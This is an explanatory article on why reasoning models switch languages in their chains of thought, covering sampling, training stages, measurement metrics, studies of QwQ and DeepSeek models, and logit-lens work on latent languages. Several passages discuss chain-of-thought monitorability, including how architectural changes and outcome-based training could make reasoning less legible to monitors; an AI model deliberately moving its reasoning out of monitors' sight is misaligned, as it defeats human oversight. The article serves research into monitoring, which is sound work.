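# What language mixing in model reasoning reveals about internal computation

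## How a model writes out its reasoning, and what a change of language might mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The trace usually stays in the language of the question, but a model with an English prompt will sometimes write a few lines of Chinese and go back to English, and a Chinese trace may contain many English terms. Language mixing means using a language within a trace that differs from that of the prompt or the text so far. Researchers are interested in it because the trace is the readable part of a much larger computation, and a change of language might show something about the rest.

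A small counting puzzle illustrates this. The problem, given in English, is to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The trace starts in English and finds that the least common multiple of the three numbers is 60. It then switches to Chinese with 接下来 ("next"). The Chinese lines contain the next step, which is to count the multiples of 60 between 1 and 100. One way is to list them, and the one after 60 is 60 × 2 = 120, which is over 100. The conclusion that only 60 qualifies and the final answer, 1, are in English again. That answer depends on the Chinese lines, since they contain the only reason in the trace for stopping at one number.

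### From scores to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, single characters or symbols. All tokens come from one fixed vocabulary that includes English words, Chinese characters and digits. The model turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes the row through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the numbers, called activations, using information from earlier tokens in the text. After the last layer, a final step turns the activations at the latest position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. So at the point where the puzzle trace has 接下来, the English word "Next" also had a score. Researchers can apply the same step early, to a middle layer, in a technique called the logit lens.

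The software converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens, with each token's probability proportional to exp(score / T). Suppose "Next" scores 2 points higher than 接下来, and ignore every other token. The Chinese word is then drawn about 12% of the time at temperature 1, about 2% at 0.5, and about 27% at 2. It is never drawn at temperature 0, which by convention means always taking the top-scoring token (greedy decoding). Above zero, the same prompt submitted twice can give different texts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code generation, treats this variation as a sign of real uncertainty in the model's predictions rather than as a bug.

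The uncertainty varies widely from token to token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured it in reasoning traces using entropy, which is low when one candidate has nearly all the probability and high when many candidates share it. Most tokens were nearly certain, including the ends of words, bits of code and parts of formulas. A minority had high entropy, and these were often connectives such as "wait", "however" or "since". The paper calls them forking tokens because a different choice there can send the reasoning down a different path. 接下来 is also a connective, but without the scores we can't tell how uncertain the choice was.

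Once the software has drawn a token, it adds the token to the text, and the model starts again with the longer text as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this loop matters for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Information in a Transformer moves up through the layers and across to later positions, never back down, so a result that first appears in the upper layers can reach the lower layers only as a written token. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point, which makes the trace a kind of working memory. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to writing down an intermediate result in a hard maths problem and then continuing from the note.

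A token that switches the language is the output of one round of computation and an input to all later ones. After writing 接下来 ("next"), the model is continuing a text that has just turned Chinese, so more Chinese is much more likely than it was one token earlier. One improbable sampled token could in principle lead to a whole Chinese sentence.

How much of a model's computation has to go through the text depends on its architecture, and architectures are changing. Hashim relays a September 2026 report in *The Information* that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that much of its reasoning still has to go through the written trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought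 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written trace. The more computation a model can do between tokens, the less of its reasoning can be reflected in the text, including in the language it uses.

### What training asks of the trace

The scores come from training, which for a reasoning model usually has several stages that affect its use of language very differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web and in many languages. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate selected good responses. Preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, raises the probability of responses that people rate highly. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that the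 responses in supervised fine-tuning and preference training are mostly monolingual, because people find monolingual text easier to read, and that this suppresses mixing.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest training stage and produces reasoning models. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that preceded right answers. The basic method does not grade the trace itself. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace in this stage to the model's activations, because training shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the trace uses one language or two, unless the developer adds a reward for language consistency, as DeepSeek did for its R1 model. Li and colleagues compared models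 from successive stages and identified RLVR as the stage that leads to frequent language mixing.

### The o1 reports of January 2025

Alibaba Cloud's Qwen team documented language mixing before most people had heard of it. Its description of QwQ-32B-Preview, an openly licensed reasoning model, listed language mixing first among the model's limitations. The software blogger Willison (2024) noted the model's release in *QwQ* on 27 November 2024.

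Language mixing drew wider attention with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* traces the complaints to a post on X of 5 January. It also cites a later post by Rishab Jain, who had exchanged more than five messages with o1 pro, none of them in Chinese, and found it reasoning in Chinese. TechSpot collected similar reports, some involving Persian, on tasks as simple as counting.

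People proposed explanations within days. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind suspected the training data, because AI companies buy expert-level reasoning examples from labelling firms, many of them in China. Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, wondered whether closed developers were using open datasets from Chinese groups. Others thought the switches were efficient. The engineer Rohan Paul suggested that some languages might need fewer tokens for some problems, and Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face compared the switching to being bilingual and preferring to do sums in Chinese, where every digit is one syllable. An online commentator, Raj Mehta, proposed that the model works with abstract concepts tied to no language and writes in whichever one fits the problem best. Matthew Guzdial, of the University of Alberta, doubted that the model distinguishes languages at all, saying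 that they are "all just text" to it.

These early explanations were all informed guesses. OpenAI had not explained the behaviour, and outsiders had no access to the model's weights or training data. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI said at the time that nobody outside could back up any such observation about a system that opaque. Some of the guesses also had visible gaps. The use of Chinese labelling firms doesn't explain why Persian appeared, and a language with fewer syllables saves a model work only if it also takes fewer tokens. But the guesses already contained the main ideas of later research, and researchers have since been able to test them on models with public weights, such as QwQ.

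### Switches, odd words and strings that are not words

People who discuss strange reasoning traces often run together phenomena that have little in common beyond looking strange.

The puzzle trace switches from one natural language to another. The Chinese is ordinary, so anyone who reads Chinese or has a translation tool can follow the whole argument. The trace is harder to follow only for a reader or automated monitor that can't interpret Chinese. Mathematical notation doesn't count as a switch. Li and colleagues exclude formulas when they look for the first word in a new language, so "60 × 2 = 120" belongs to neither language.

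A trace can also stay in English but use ordinary words in senses that no English speaker would recognise. For example, a model might write "harbour" wherever a person would write "check". A program that looks for foreign scripts would miss this, and a translator couldn't help, because the meaning depends on how the model uses the word. Korbak and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which tokens take on completely different meanings that people can't decode. They think current models stay close to human usage because pretraining gives them a strong bias towards it. They also warn that reinforcement learning on outcomes may weaken that bias, and cite earlier work in which language models trained this way drifted from legible English.

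Finally, some output consists of strings that are not words in any language, such as fragments, runs of symbols, and broken code, and these may contain nothing to translate.

Evidence about one of these doesn't apply to the others. For example, a fluent Chinese sentence in an English trace isn't evidence that the model is developing a private code, and a trace written entirely in English may still be hard to understand.

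### What a switch could be evidence of

Mehta's guess, the efficiency guesses and the training-data guesses correspond to the readings of language mixing that researchers still argue over.

On the representation reading, the model's middle layers work in their own internal representations, which may be neutral between languages or lean towards one, and a switch is a place where those representations show in the text. On the strategy reading, the other language helps the model reach a right answer, so training has strengthened switching. This doesn't require the model to intend anything, only that switching led to reward often enough during RLVR. On the by-product reading, a switch is a side effect with no function in the reasoning. It could come from a pattern in the training data, chance in sampling, or a fault in the software that runs the model.

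The readings make different predictions, at least in their pure forms.

| Reading | Where switches fall | If software blocks the other language | On a re-run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | At words the middle layers already favour in the other language | Little loss, if the word was only a label for a finished computation | The other language keeps a high probability at the same points |
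| Strategy | Where the other language has a shorter or clearer term, or where the reasoning is stuck | Accuracy drops | Switches return at similar difficulties, and runs that have them succeed more often |
| By-product | Where the training data had them, or anywhere at all | Accuracy holds or improves | Trained habits return, unlucky draws mostly don't, and software faults go away on sound software |

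Real switches don't fit neatly under one reading. Li and colleagues described four patterns in traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. In one, a Chinese sentence about division by zero contains the English word "undefined", which is less ambiguous than either Chinese equivalent and takes one token instead of two. This seems to fit the strategy reading. In another, English technical terms such as "polynomial long division" appear in Chinese sentences. Li and colleagues suggest this is probably because the model has limited room to store specialised vocabulary in several languages, which fits the representation reading at least as well as the strategy reading. Chinese traces also contain stock English phrases like "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", which may simply come from the examples used in fine-tuning. Finally, the model sometimes changes language completely when it gets stuck. Li and colleagues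 see this as a possible attempt at a fresh start, but add that the model often still fails to solve the problem.

There is also evidence that switching is a by-product. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats switches as unintended drift and observes that longer outputs give it more chances to happen. If length only added chances, longer traces would contain more switches but no more per thousand tokens. Li and colleagues found that the rate itself rises slightly with length, which they take as a sign of strategy on harder problems. The feedback loop could equally explain the increase, since English already in a trace makes further English more likely. Training also affects switching in a way that is hard to explain as strategy. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) looked at which language a model falls back on when it can't reason in the user's. Models trained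 on several languages together reliably used English, while the choice was unpredictable in models trained on them in sequence.

Blocking a language switch is the most direct test of whether it is useful, and the results so far are mixed. Li and colleagues stopped QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English tokens when the prompt was in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but rose on fill-in problems in the style of the Chinese college entrance exam. The drop has more than one possible explanation. If the model learned to check its work after writing "wait a minute" in English, banning English may also stop it from checking.

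Correlations are weaker evidence, because hard problems may produce both more switching and more wrong answers. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found across more than 80,000 traces that semantically accurate switching was associated with correct answers and dense switching with incorrect ones. *x1* (2026) compared a model trained to choose its thinking language with the model it was built from. The net benefit was larger for responses in which mixing had increased than for those in which it had decreased. The difference was small on the school-level problems of the MGSM benchmark (0.26% against 0.21%) and larger on the harder MT-AIME (0.85% against 0.11%). These results support the view that some switches are a reasoning strategy, but the result for dense switching counts against that view for others.

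Re-runs are the least explored of the tests. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the switches they saw, but a second run would only repeat the first. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) used a better design to study reasoning in general. It took one completion for each MATH500 problem, cut it at five points where the model's uncertainty had jumped and five where it had not, and generated the rest 16 times from each cut. Both the text and the conclusions varied much more after the uncertain points. A researcher could likewise cut the puzzle trace just before 接下来, continue it 16 times, and count how many continuations switch to Chinese. A high count would rule out chance, although it would not separate a trained habit from a useful strategy or a leaning in the middle layers. No one seems to have published such a count for language switches.

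## When and how models change language

In the counting puzzle, the model clearly switches into Chinese once and back once. To compare thousands of traces, researchers need a program that detects languages and a metric that summarizes the results. They have used different detectors and metrics, and some of their findings depend on which ones they chose.

### Measuring the mix

The entropy that describes uncertainty over the next token can also describe how evenly a text is divided between languages. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, split every trace into lines and ran fastText, an automatic language detector, on each line. They then calculated the share of each language. In their example, a set of traces is 50% English, 20% French and 30% Chinese. With natural logarithms, its entropy is

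H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.35 + 0.32 + 0.36 = 1.03 nats.

Text in a single language scores 0. The most that three languages can score is 1.10, when each has a third of the lines.

A model that gets a question in Hindi and reasons entirely in English has an entropy of 0, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model stayed in the language of the prompt. Because the shares in the example are averages over a whole dataset, a model can also score high without mixing languages in any single trace. It would score 0.69 if it reasoned entirely in French on half the questions and entirely in English on the other half.

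Measures from linguistics work on words instead of lines. Lin and Jurgens use several of these measures. A sentence that Li and colleagues found in a QwQ-32B-Preview trace shows how they work: 比如当 x = 0 时，因为除法会 undefined (roughly, that the division is undefined if x is 0). The sentence has six Chinese words, one English word and three symbols that belong to no language.

The code-mixing index is the share of words, excluding symbols, that are not in the dominant language. Here six of the seven words are in the dominant language, so the index is (7 − 6) / 7, or 0.14. The switch rate is the share of neighbouring word pairs in which the language changes. Excluding the formula, there are six pairs and one change, so the rate is 1/6, or 0.17.

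Burstiness measures how uneven the stretches between switches are. If μ is the average length of a stretch and σ is the standard deviation of the lengths, burstiness is (σ − μ) / (σ + μ). The sentence has stretches of six words and one word, so μ is 3.5, σ is 2.5 and burstiness is −0.17. Burstiness would be −1 if all stretches had the same length. A text with one stretch of 100 words and four stretches of one word would score 0.31.

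All of these numbers change if a program mistakes the formula for English.

| Measure | Formula left out | "x = 0" counted as English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of the word shares (nats) | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Code-mixing index | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Switch rate | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Burstiness | −0.17 | −0.38 |

For this reason, Li and colleagues remove mathematical notation before they count. A line-by-line detector makes the opposite error on this sentence. It gives the whole line one label, probably Chinese, so the English word isn't counted.

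### Prompt language, difficulty and subject

Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, several smaller models distilled from it (trained to imitate its output), Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3 models, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The first set of problems was knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out which characters are which. For example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. In this case, Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. The puzzles came in six languages and seven difficulty levels, from two characters to eight. The second set was a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 18 subjects in 15 languages.

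Mixing was greatest when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. These are the entropies for the puzzles:

| Model | English | Chinese | French | Hindi | Arabic | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
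| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The pattern is clear for French and Hindi but not for Arabic and Japanese, where DeepSeek-R1 and the 14B model scored lower than on Chinese prompts. An entropy of 0.01 means that nearly all the lines had the same label, but it doesn't show whether that label was Japanese.

The final answers stayed closer to the language of the prompt than the reasoning traces did. Wang and colleagues don't find this surprising, since training feedback mostly concerns the answer. Users can therefore learn little from the answer alone about which languages the model used to reach it.

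Entropy also rose with difficulty for most of the models and languages. In mathematics, the average for R1-Distill-Llama-70B rose from 0.11 on elementary questions to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Gemini's averages at the same levels were 0.51, 0.74 and 0.84. The increase was smaller in other subjects and sometimes absent. For example, the 7B distilled model's entropy in chemistry was 0.21 at both high-school and college level.

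Models mixed languages more in science, technology and mathematics than in the humanities, the social sciences and other subjects. Difficulty doesn't seem to be the reason, because the models were about as accurate in the technical subjects as in the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of subject itself matters.

### Formulas, Persian and the length of the trace

Technical subjects also have more formulas, which are hard for a language detector to classify. Wang and colleagues label a line "unknown" if the detector's confidence is below 0.5, and they note that such lines are usually mixed or mostly symbols. If the entropy calculation treats "unknown" as another language, a trace written entirely in Hindi with 10% formula lines scores 0.33, about the same as the 70B model's average for high-school mathematics. Leaving out the unknown lines would avoid this but would also discard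 many of the lines that mix languages.

The order of the subjects fits this worry. At high-school level, mathematics has the highest entropy for most of the models, followed by physics, chemistry and computer science, which is roughly how one might rank them by notation. So part of the difference between technical and other subjects could come from the detector. The puzzles are better evidence that difficulty matters, since they are about people making statements and need little notation. Wang and colleagues also counted scripts, which doesn't require fastText, in the 70B model's traces for Hindi puzzles. As difficulty increased, the share of Latin script rose and the share of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, fell. Single-letter variables would also count as Latin script, but they'd have to become much more common to explain a large shift.

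Detectors can also confuse similar languages. When the prompt was in Arabic, the detector found Arabic, English, Chinese and Persian in the traces of R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Persian is not related to Arabic by descent, but it uses the Arabic script with a few extra letters and has many Arabic loanwords, so the detector could easily mislabel a short Arabic line containing a name and a symbol or two. The Persian could also be real. Lin and Jurgens cite earlier work in which models were more likely to switch between similar languages, and some of the complaints about o1 mentioned Persian. Counting scripts would not separate the two languages, but someone who reads both could quickly settle the question for these traces. A cruder check would be to search the lines labeled Persian for letters that Arabic lacks, such as پ and گ.

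Trace length complicates the finding about difficulty. Harder problems tend to get longer traces, and a longer trace can score higher on entropy even if the model is no more likely to switch at any given line. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of changing to English at each line and never changes back. On average, English would make up about 10% of a 20-line trace and about 37% of a 100-line one. The entropy of these average shares would rise from 0.32 to 0.66.

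Extra opportunities to switch can't be the whole explanation for QwQ-32B-Preview, because Li and colleagues found a slight rise in switches per token. They also found that longer traces had a larger fraction of text in the other language, but this is weaker evidence, since a model that tends to stay in English after switching to it would produce the same result.

### Four kinds of switch in QwQ-32B-Preview

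Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview the MATH500 competition problems in English and in Chinese translation. The model switched languages at least once in 77.4% of its reasoning traces for Chinese prompts, but in only 0.6% of those for English prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that English is the model's preferred language for reasoning.

Li and colleagues described four patterns in these traces. The most common is a short English phrase, such as "undefined", in Chinese text. Occasionally, a Chinese phrase appears in English text instead. One trace about two parallel lines contains "the ratio of 相似 triangles", where 相似 means "similar".

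These phrases can be hard to distinguish from technical terms, since "undefined" is both. Clearer cases include a Chinese sentence that mentions a "Pythagorean identity" and another that compares an equation to the "Cauchy" equation.

The stock English phrases include "wait a minute", "Final Answer", and "maybe", which appears at the start of a Chinese sentence about finding a polynomial. "Maybe" doesn't seem to add precision or save many tokens there, so it looks more like a habit from training.

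When the model is stuck and switches language completely, the switch can begin mid-sentence. In one trace, the model suggests in Chinese that the problem might contain an error, begins an alternative with 或者 ("or"), then continues in English with "perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4" and stays in English from there. The switch happens at a connective, as it did in the counting puzzle, and connectives are often forking tokens.

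Switches are also unevenly spread over the traces, so the average doesn't describe a typical trace. With Chinese prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 7.22 switches per problem. A visit to English usually takes two switches, one out and one back, so this is between three and four visits. If visits came at random with the same average for every problem, about 3% of the traces would have none, but 22.6% had none. The clustering is stronger in the later QwQ-32B, which switched in only 29.2% of its traces but averaged 6.20 switches over all problems, or about 21 for each trace that had any. Differences in trace length probably explain some of this. Some problems may also call for more English terms than others, and English already in the text makes further English more likely.

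A model can therefore mix languages often and still have a low entropy. With Chinese prompts, Li and colleagues found switches in 27.1% of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, but only 0.38% of the tokens were in English. Wang and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.08 for the same model on Chinese puzzles. The tasks differ, but the results are compatible because the English in these traces mostly appears a word or two at a time, which hardly affects the language of a line.

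### Quoting the prompt and thinking in another language

QwQ-32B-Preview is fluent in both of the languages that Li and colleagues used. When prompts are in languages that a model handles less well, another pattern is common, which Yong and colleagues (2025) named "quote-and-think". They observed it in s1, a family of models trained mainly to reason in English. Lin and Jurgens found the same pattern in a much wider range of models. They report that the trace often quotes part of the prompt in its original language or translates it into a language with more training data. For example, a trace for a Korean question may be in English but quote Korean phrases one at a time to work out their meaning.

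Every quotation is in one sense a switch, and it raises the code-mixing index and the switch rate. But the quoted Korean words come from the prompt, so they are weak evidence of which language the model tends to use. The language of the surrounding text is better evidence.

Lin and Jurgens built CORE, a collection of traces, to cover more of this variety. It has about 14,000 traces from 17 models, with prompts in 23 languages and 12 scripts. They used half of the traces to build a taxonomy of switching. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the switching in each trace, and a clustering program grouped the descriptions. Lin and Jurgens then sorted the groups by hand, drawing on research on bilingual speakers. A human check of 100 descriptions found 85% of them plausible.

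The taxonomy describes a switch by its function, its form and its coherence. Functions include translating the prompt, clearing up an ambiguous word, and keeping a word from the prompt because translating it might change the meaning. Form covers the length of a switch, from a word to a whole trace, and what each language is used for. For instance, a model might quote in Swahili and use English for technical terms, self-correction and fillers like "Okay, so". Li and colleagues' technical terms and stock phrases both fit here, since the model uses English for them whatever language the rest of the trace is in.

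Coherence has two main parts, fluency and accuracy. A switch is fluent if it reads naturally and accurate if the words mean what they should in context. Traces for Burmese prompts scored high on fluency but lower on accuracy, so a mixed trace can read smoothly and still use the wrong words. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, assigned the scores. Its fluency ratings correlated at 0.45 with the reference ratings in an existing collection of mixed-language text, so they are a rough guide.

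Lin and Jurgens calculated the word-level measures on the other half of the collection, leaving out English prompts, which rarely lead to switching. Their detection software labelled 93.3% of words correctly in a test on 140 traces, an error rate that seriously limits its use for counting switches. At that rate, a 1,000-word trace would have 67 mislabelled words. If each stood alone among correctly labelled words, it would create two false switches, for a rate of about 0.13 per word. QwQ-32B-Preview's measured rate with Chinese prompts was one switch per 217 tokens, or less than 0.005 per token. The effect should be smaller in practice, because errors probably cluster on particular words and Lin and Jurgens first used Qwen3.5-27B to pick out the traces that contain several languages. Even so, their switch rates are much less reliable than their figures for the dominant language, which a few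 mislabelled words won't change.

### Chinese reasoning for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts

In linguistics, the matrix language of a mixed text is the one that supplies the grammar, but Lin and Jurgens use the term for the language with the most tokens. The matrix language of the models' reasoning was English for most prompt languages other than English. For Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts, it was often Chinese, with words from the prompt language mixed in.

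These languages belong to different families and use different scripts, and none has a writing system close to Chinese. Similarity between languages, which earlier work suggested influences switching, therefore can't explain the choice. Switching to a language the model handles better would make sense, but that doesn't explain why Korean or Swahili prompts lead to English and Thai prompts lead to Chinese.

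The choice of models may partly explain the pattern. Nine of the 17 models officially support only English and Chinese among the prompt languages, so Chinese is an obvious alternative to English for them. Seven of these nine are DeepSeek-R1 or distilled from it, and the other two are QwQ-32B and Kimi k1.5. Different models also answered different sets of questions, and not every set covers every language, so the Thai and Korean results may come from somewhat different mixtures of models and tasks. Comparing results within each model would show how much of the pattern remains.

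Other results already suggest that the model matters. Wang and colleagues found that the Hindi traces of R1-Distill-Llama-70B contained more Latin script as the puzzles got harder. Lin and Jurgens contrast their results with those of Winata and colleagues (2026), who found that nine models from five families consistently reasoned in English, even when most of the prompt was in another language. Some models reason in Chinese about Hindi questions on some tasks, but it isn't safe to generalize this to all models.

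### Non-Latin text in OpenAI's reasoning

Switches out of English are rare in all of these studies, and DeepSeek-R1 made none on Li and colleagues' English prompts. But the complaints about o1 involved English prompts, and the clearest published figures so far for this kind of switch also come from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports an evaluation by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception and sabotage. Non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the tokens in the reasoning of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2 called Robin Alpha. GPT-5.3-Codex's rate was roughly 34 times that of GPT-5.

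Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English words in otherwise English sentences. This resembles the short phrases in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces more than the Chinese passage in the counting puzzle. The words were also more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. Sensible substitutions fit the view that the model represents a meaning and can write it in more than one language. Loops suggest that the process is going wrong, which may make unlikely tokens of all kinds more common. Both explanations could apply to the same model, and a single percentage can't show how much of the foreign text each accounts for.

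The percentage is also a crude measure of mixing. It could be too low because it leaves out Spanish, French and every other language in Latin script, or too high if Greek letters in formulas count as non-Latin text. The figures come from Apollo's safety tests, so the rate in ordinary programming might be different. If Apollo gave all three models similar tasks, these problems affect the comparison between models less than the figures themselves. Only a very large change in the use of Greek letters could produce a 34-fold increase.

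It is less clear whether the increase lasted. Apollo later tested GPT-5.6 Sol against several earlier models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI's published summary of the results includes no figure for non-Latin text. The UK AI Security Institute's results for the same model don't include one either. The institute could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so it could not follow the trend across them.

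## Reading the middle layers as words

Counts of switches describe the text a model writes, but on the representation reading, the cause of a switch is in the middle layers, which may lean towards a different language from the text. The most common way to check for this is the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer into words. The language of those words is the model's latent language, which can differ from the language of the output.

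### From activations to probabilities

Each layer of a Transformer adds an update to the row of numbers it receives, so the row has the same length after every layer. The logit lens can therefore apply the model's final step to the row from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers had added nothing.

This step starts with normalisation, which rescales the activation h to a standard size. The output matrix then gives every token a score. It has one row of numbers, u, for each token in the vocabulary, and the score is the sum of the products when you multiply u and the normalised activation number by number. At temperature 1, the probability of a token t is

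P(t) = exp(u_t · norm(h)) / Σ exp(u_s · norm(h)),

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the vocabulary only three tokens. The first number tracks whether the meaning is "flower", and the second tracks the language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. The rows of the output matrix are (2, −1) for "flower", (2, 1) for its Chinese equivalent, 花, and (−2, −1) for "rock". The activation at a middle layer is (7, −1). Normalisation divides it by its root mean square, √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5, which gives (1.4, −0.2). The score for "flower" is 2 × 1.4 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 3.0.

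| | Middle layer: (7, −1) | Last layer: (7, 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised activation | (1.4, −0.2) | (1, 1) |
| "flower" | score 3.0, 60% | score 1.0, 12% |
| 花 | score 2.6, 40% | score 3.0, 88% |
| "rock" | score −2.6, under 1% | score −3.0, under 1% |

The later layers added (0, 8), which changed the language but not the meaning. The middle activation is mostly about flowers and only slightly English, but a chart of the top token at each layer would show "flower" and then 花, as if the model had produced an English word and translated it. The difference between a slightly English activation and an English word is much harder to see in real activations, which have thousands of numbers and no single one for meaning or for language.

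### Three phases in Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of reading a latent language in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They studied Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. English made up 89.7% of the training data and Chinese 0.13%, which was still 2.6 billion tokens.

Many tokens belong to several languages ("an" is common in English, French and German), so Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts with one obvious next word in a known language. A translation prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the Chinese blank. Other prompts asked the model to repeat a Chinese word or to fill in the word missing from a definition. They chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so they could read both probabilities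 directly from the lens. They also ran the tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out any word that began with the same token as its English translation.

In the 70B model, translation into Chinese went through three phases. Up to about layer 40, the lens gave nearly uniform probabilities, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15, and neither the Chinese word nor the English one stood out. From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy was only 1 or 2 bits and the English word was more probable. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word became more probable. The smaller models showed the same pattern, as did the fill-in task.

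Wendler and colleagues prefer the account that Llama 2's middle layers work in a "concept space" that belongs to no language, but where concepts lie closer to English words than to others because the model saw so much English in training. In the toy example, this is an activation of (7, −1). They considered the more natural account, that the model translates into English, works in English and translates back, but did not favor it. They measured how closely each activation lined up with the rows of the output matrix, on a scale where the rows themselves average 100%. The figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, so most of what the middle layers hold has little to do with the immediate choice of a token.

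The repetition task was a partial exception. In most languages the English word still came first, but the Chinese word rose alongside the English one or even ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary explains the difference. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian, and the detour through English seems shorter when a language's words have their own tokens.

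If QwQ-32B-Preview's middle layers lean towards English, that could explain why the model so often put English into its Chinese traces and so rarely put Chinese into its English ones. Results for Llama 2 can't establish that QwQ's layers lean this way. Outside the Llama 2 family, Wendler and colleagues had only early evidence from one model, Mistral-7B, and they call their tasks toy-like.

### Models with more Japanese, and longer texts

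If the English lean comes from the training data, different data should change it. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with two models of the same size trained on much more Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, the researchers used words that the two languages write differently. Many of these words take several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the lens probabilities of each word's tokens.

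| Model | Share of English and Japanese in training | Latent language for Japanese | For French | For Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% and 0.1% | English | English | English |
| Swallow | 10% and 90% in the added round | Both | Both, English higher | Both, English higher |
| LLM-jp | 50% and 50% | Japanese | Mostly English | Mostly Japanese |

LLM-jp leaned towards whichever of its main languages was more closely related to the output language. More surprisingly, Japanese was visible in Swallow's middle layers, perhaps because it came last in training. It made up only about 4% of Swallow's total training data, since the added round covered 100 billion tokens, compared with 2,000 billion for the original Llama 2.

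Zhong and colleagues also subtracted Swallow's activations at layer 26 from those at layer 40 and averaged the difference over 30 pairs of English and Japanese words. Adding this average to a layer-26 activation changed the lens's top tokens from English to Japanese words with the same meaning. The large changes were in only a few of the 5,120 dimensions, much like the (0, 8) in the toy example. This supports the view that meaning and language are largely separate in the activations.

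Sometimes the content changed along with the language. In Japan the school year begins in April. When the researchers asked Llama 2 in Japanese which month the school year begins, the most likely words in the middle layers were "September" and "nine", the usual American answer, and the correct 四 ("four") appeared only in later layers. In Swallow the wrong number appeared at a single layer, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear at all. Zhong and colleagues think the latent language biases the answer. But the training data of a mostly English model contains many more examples of school years starting in September, so the model could make this mistake even if its middle layers represented concepts without using any language.

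Single-word answers are a narrow test, so Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four larger models write whole sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the lens readings. In a French sentence by Llama-3.1-70B about a boat on a lake, the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. Nouns and verbs generally appeared in English more often than function words. The share of Mandarin words that appeared in English was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose developers trained it on 23 languages.

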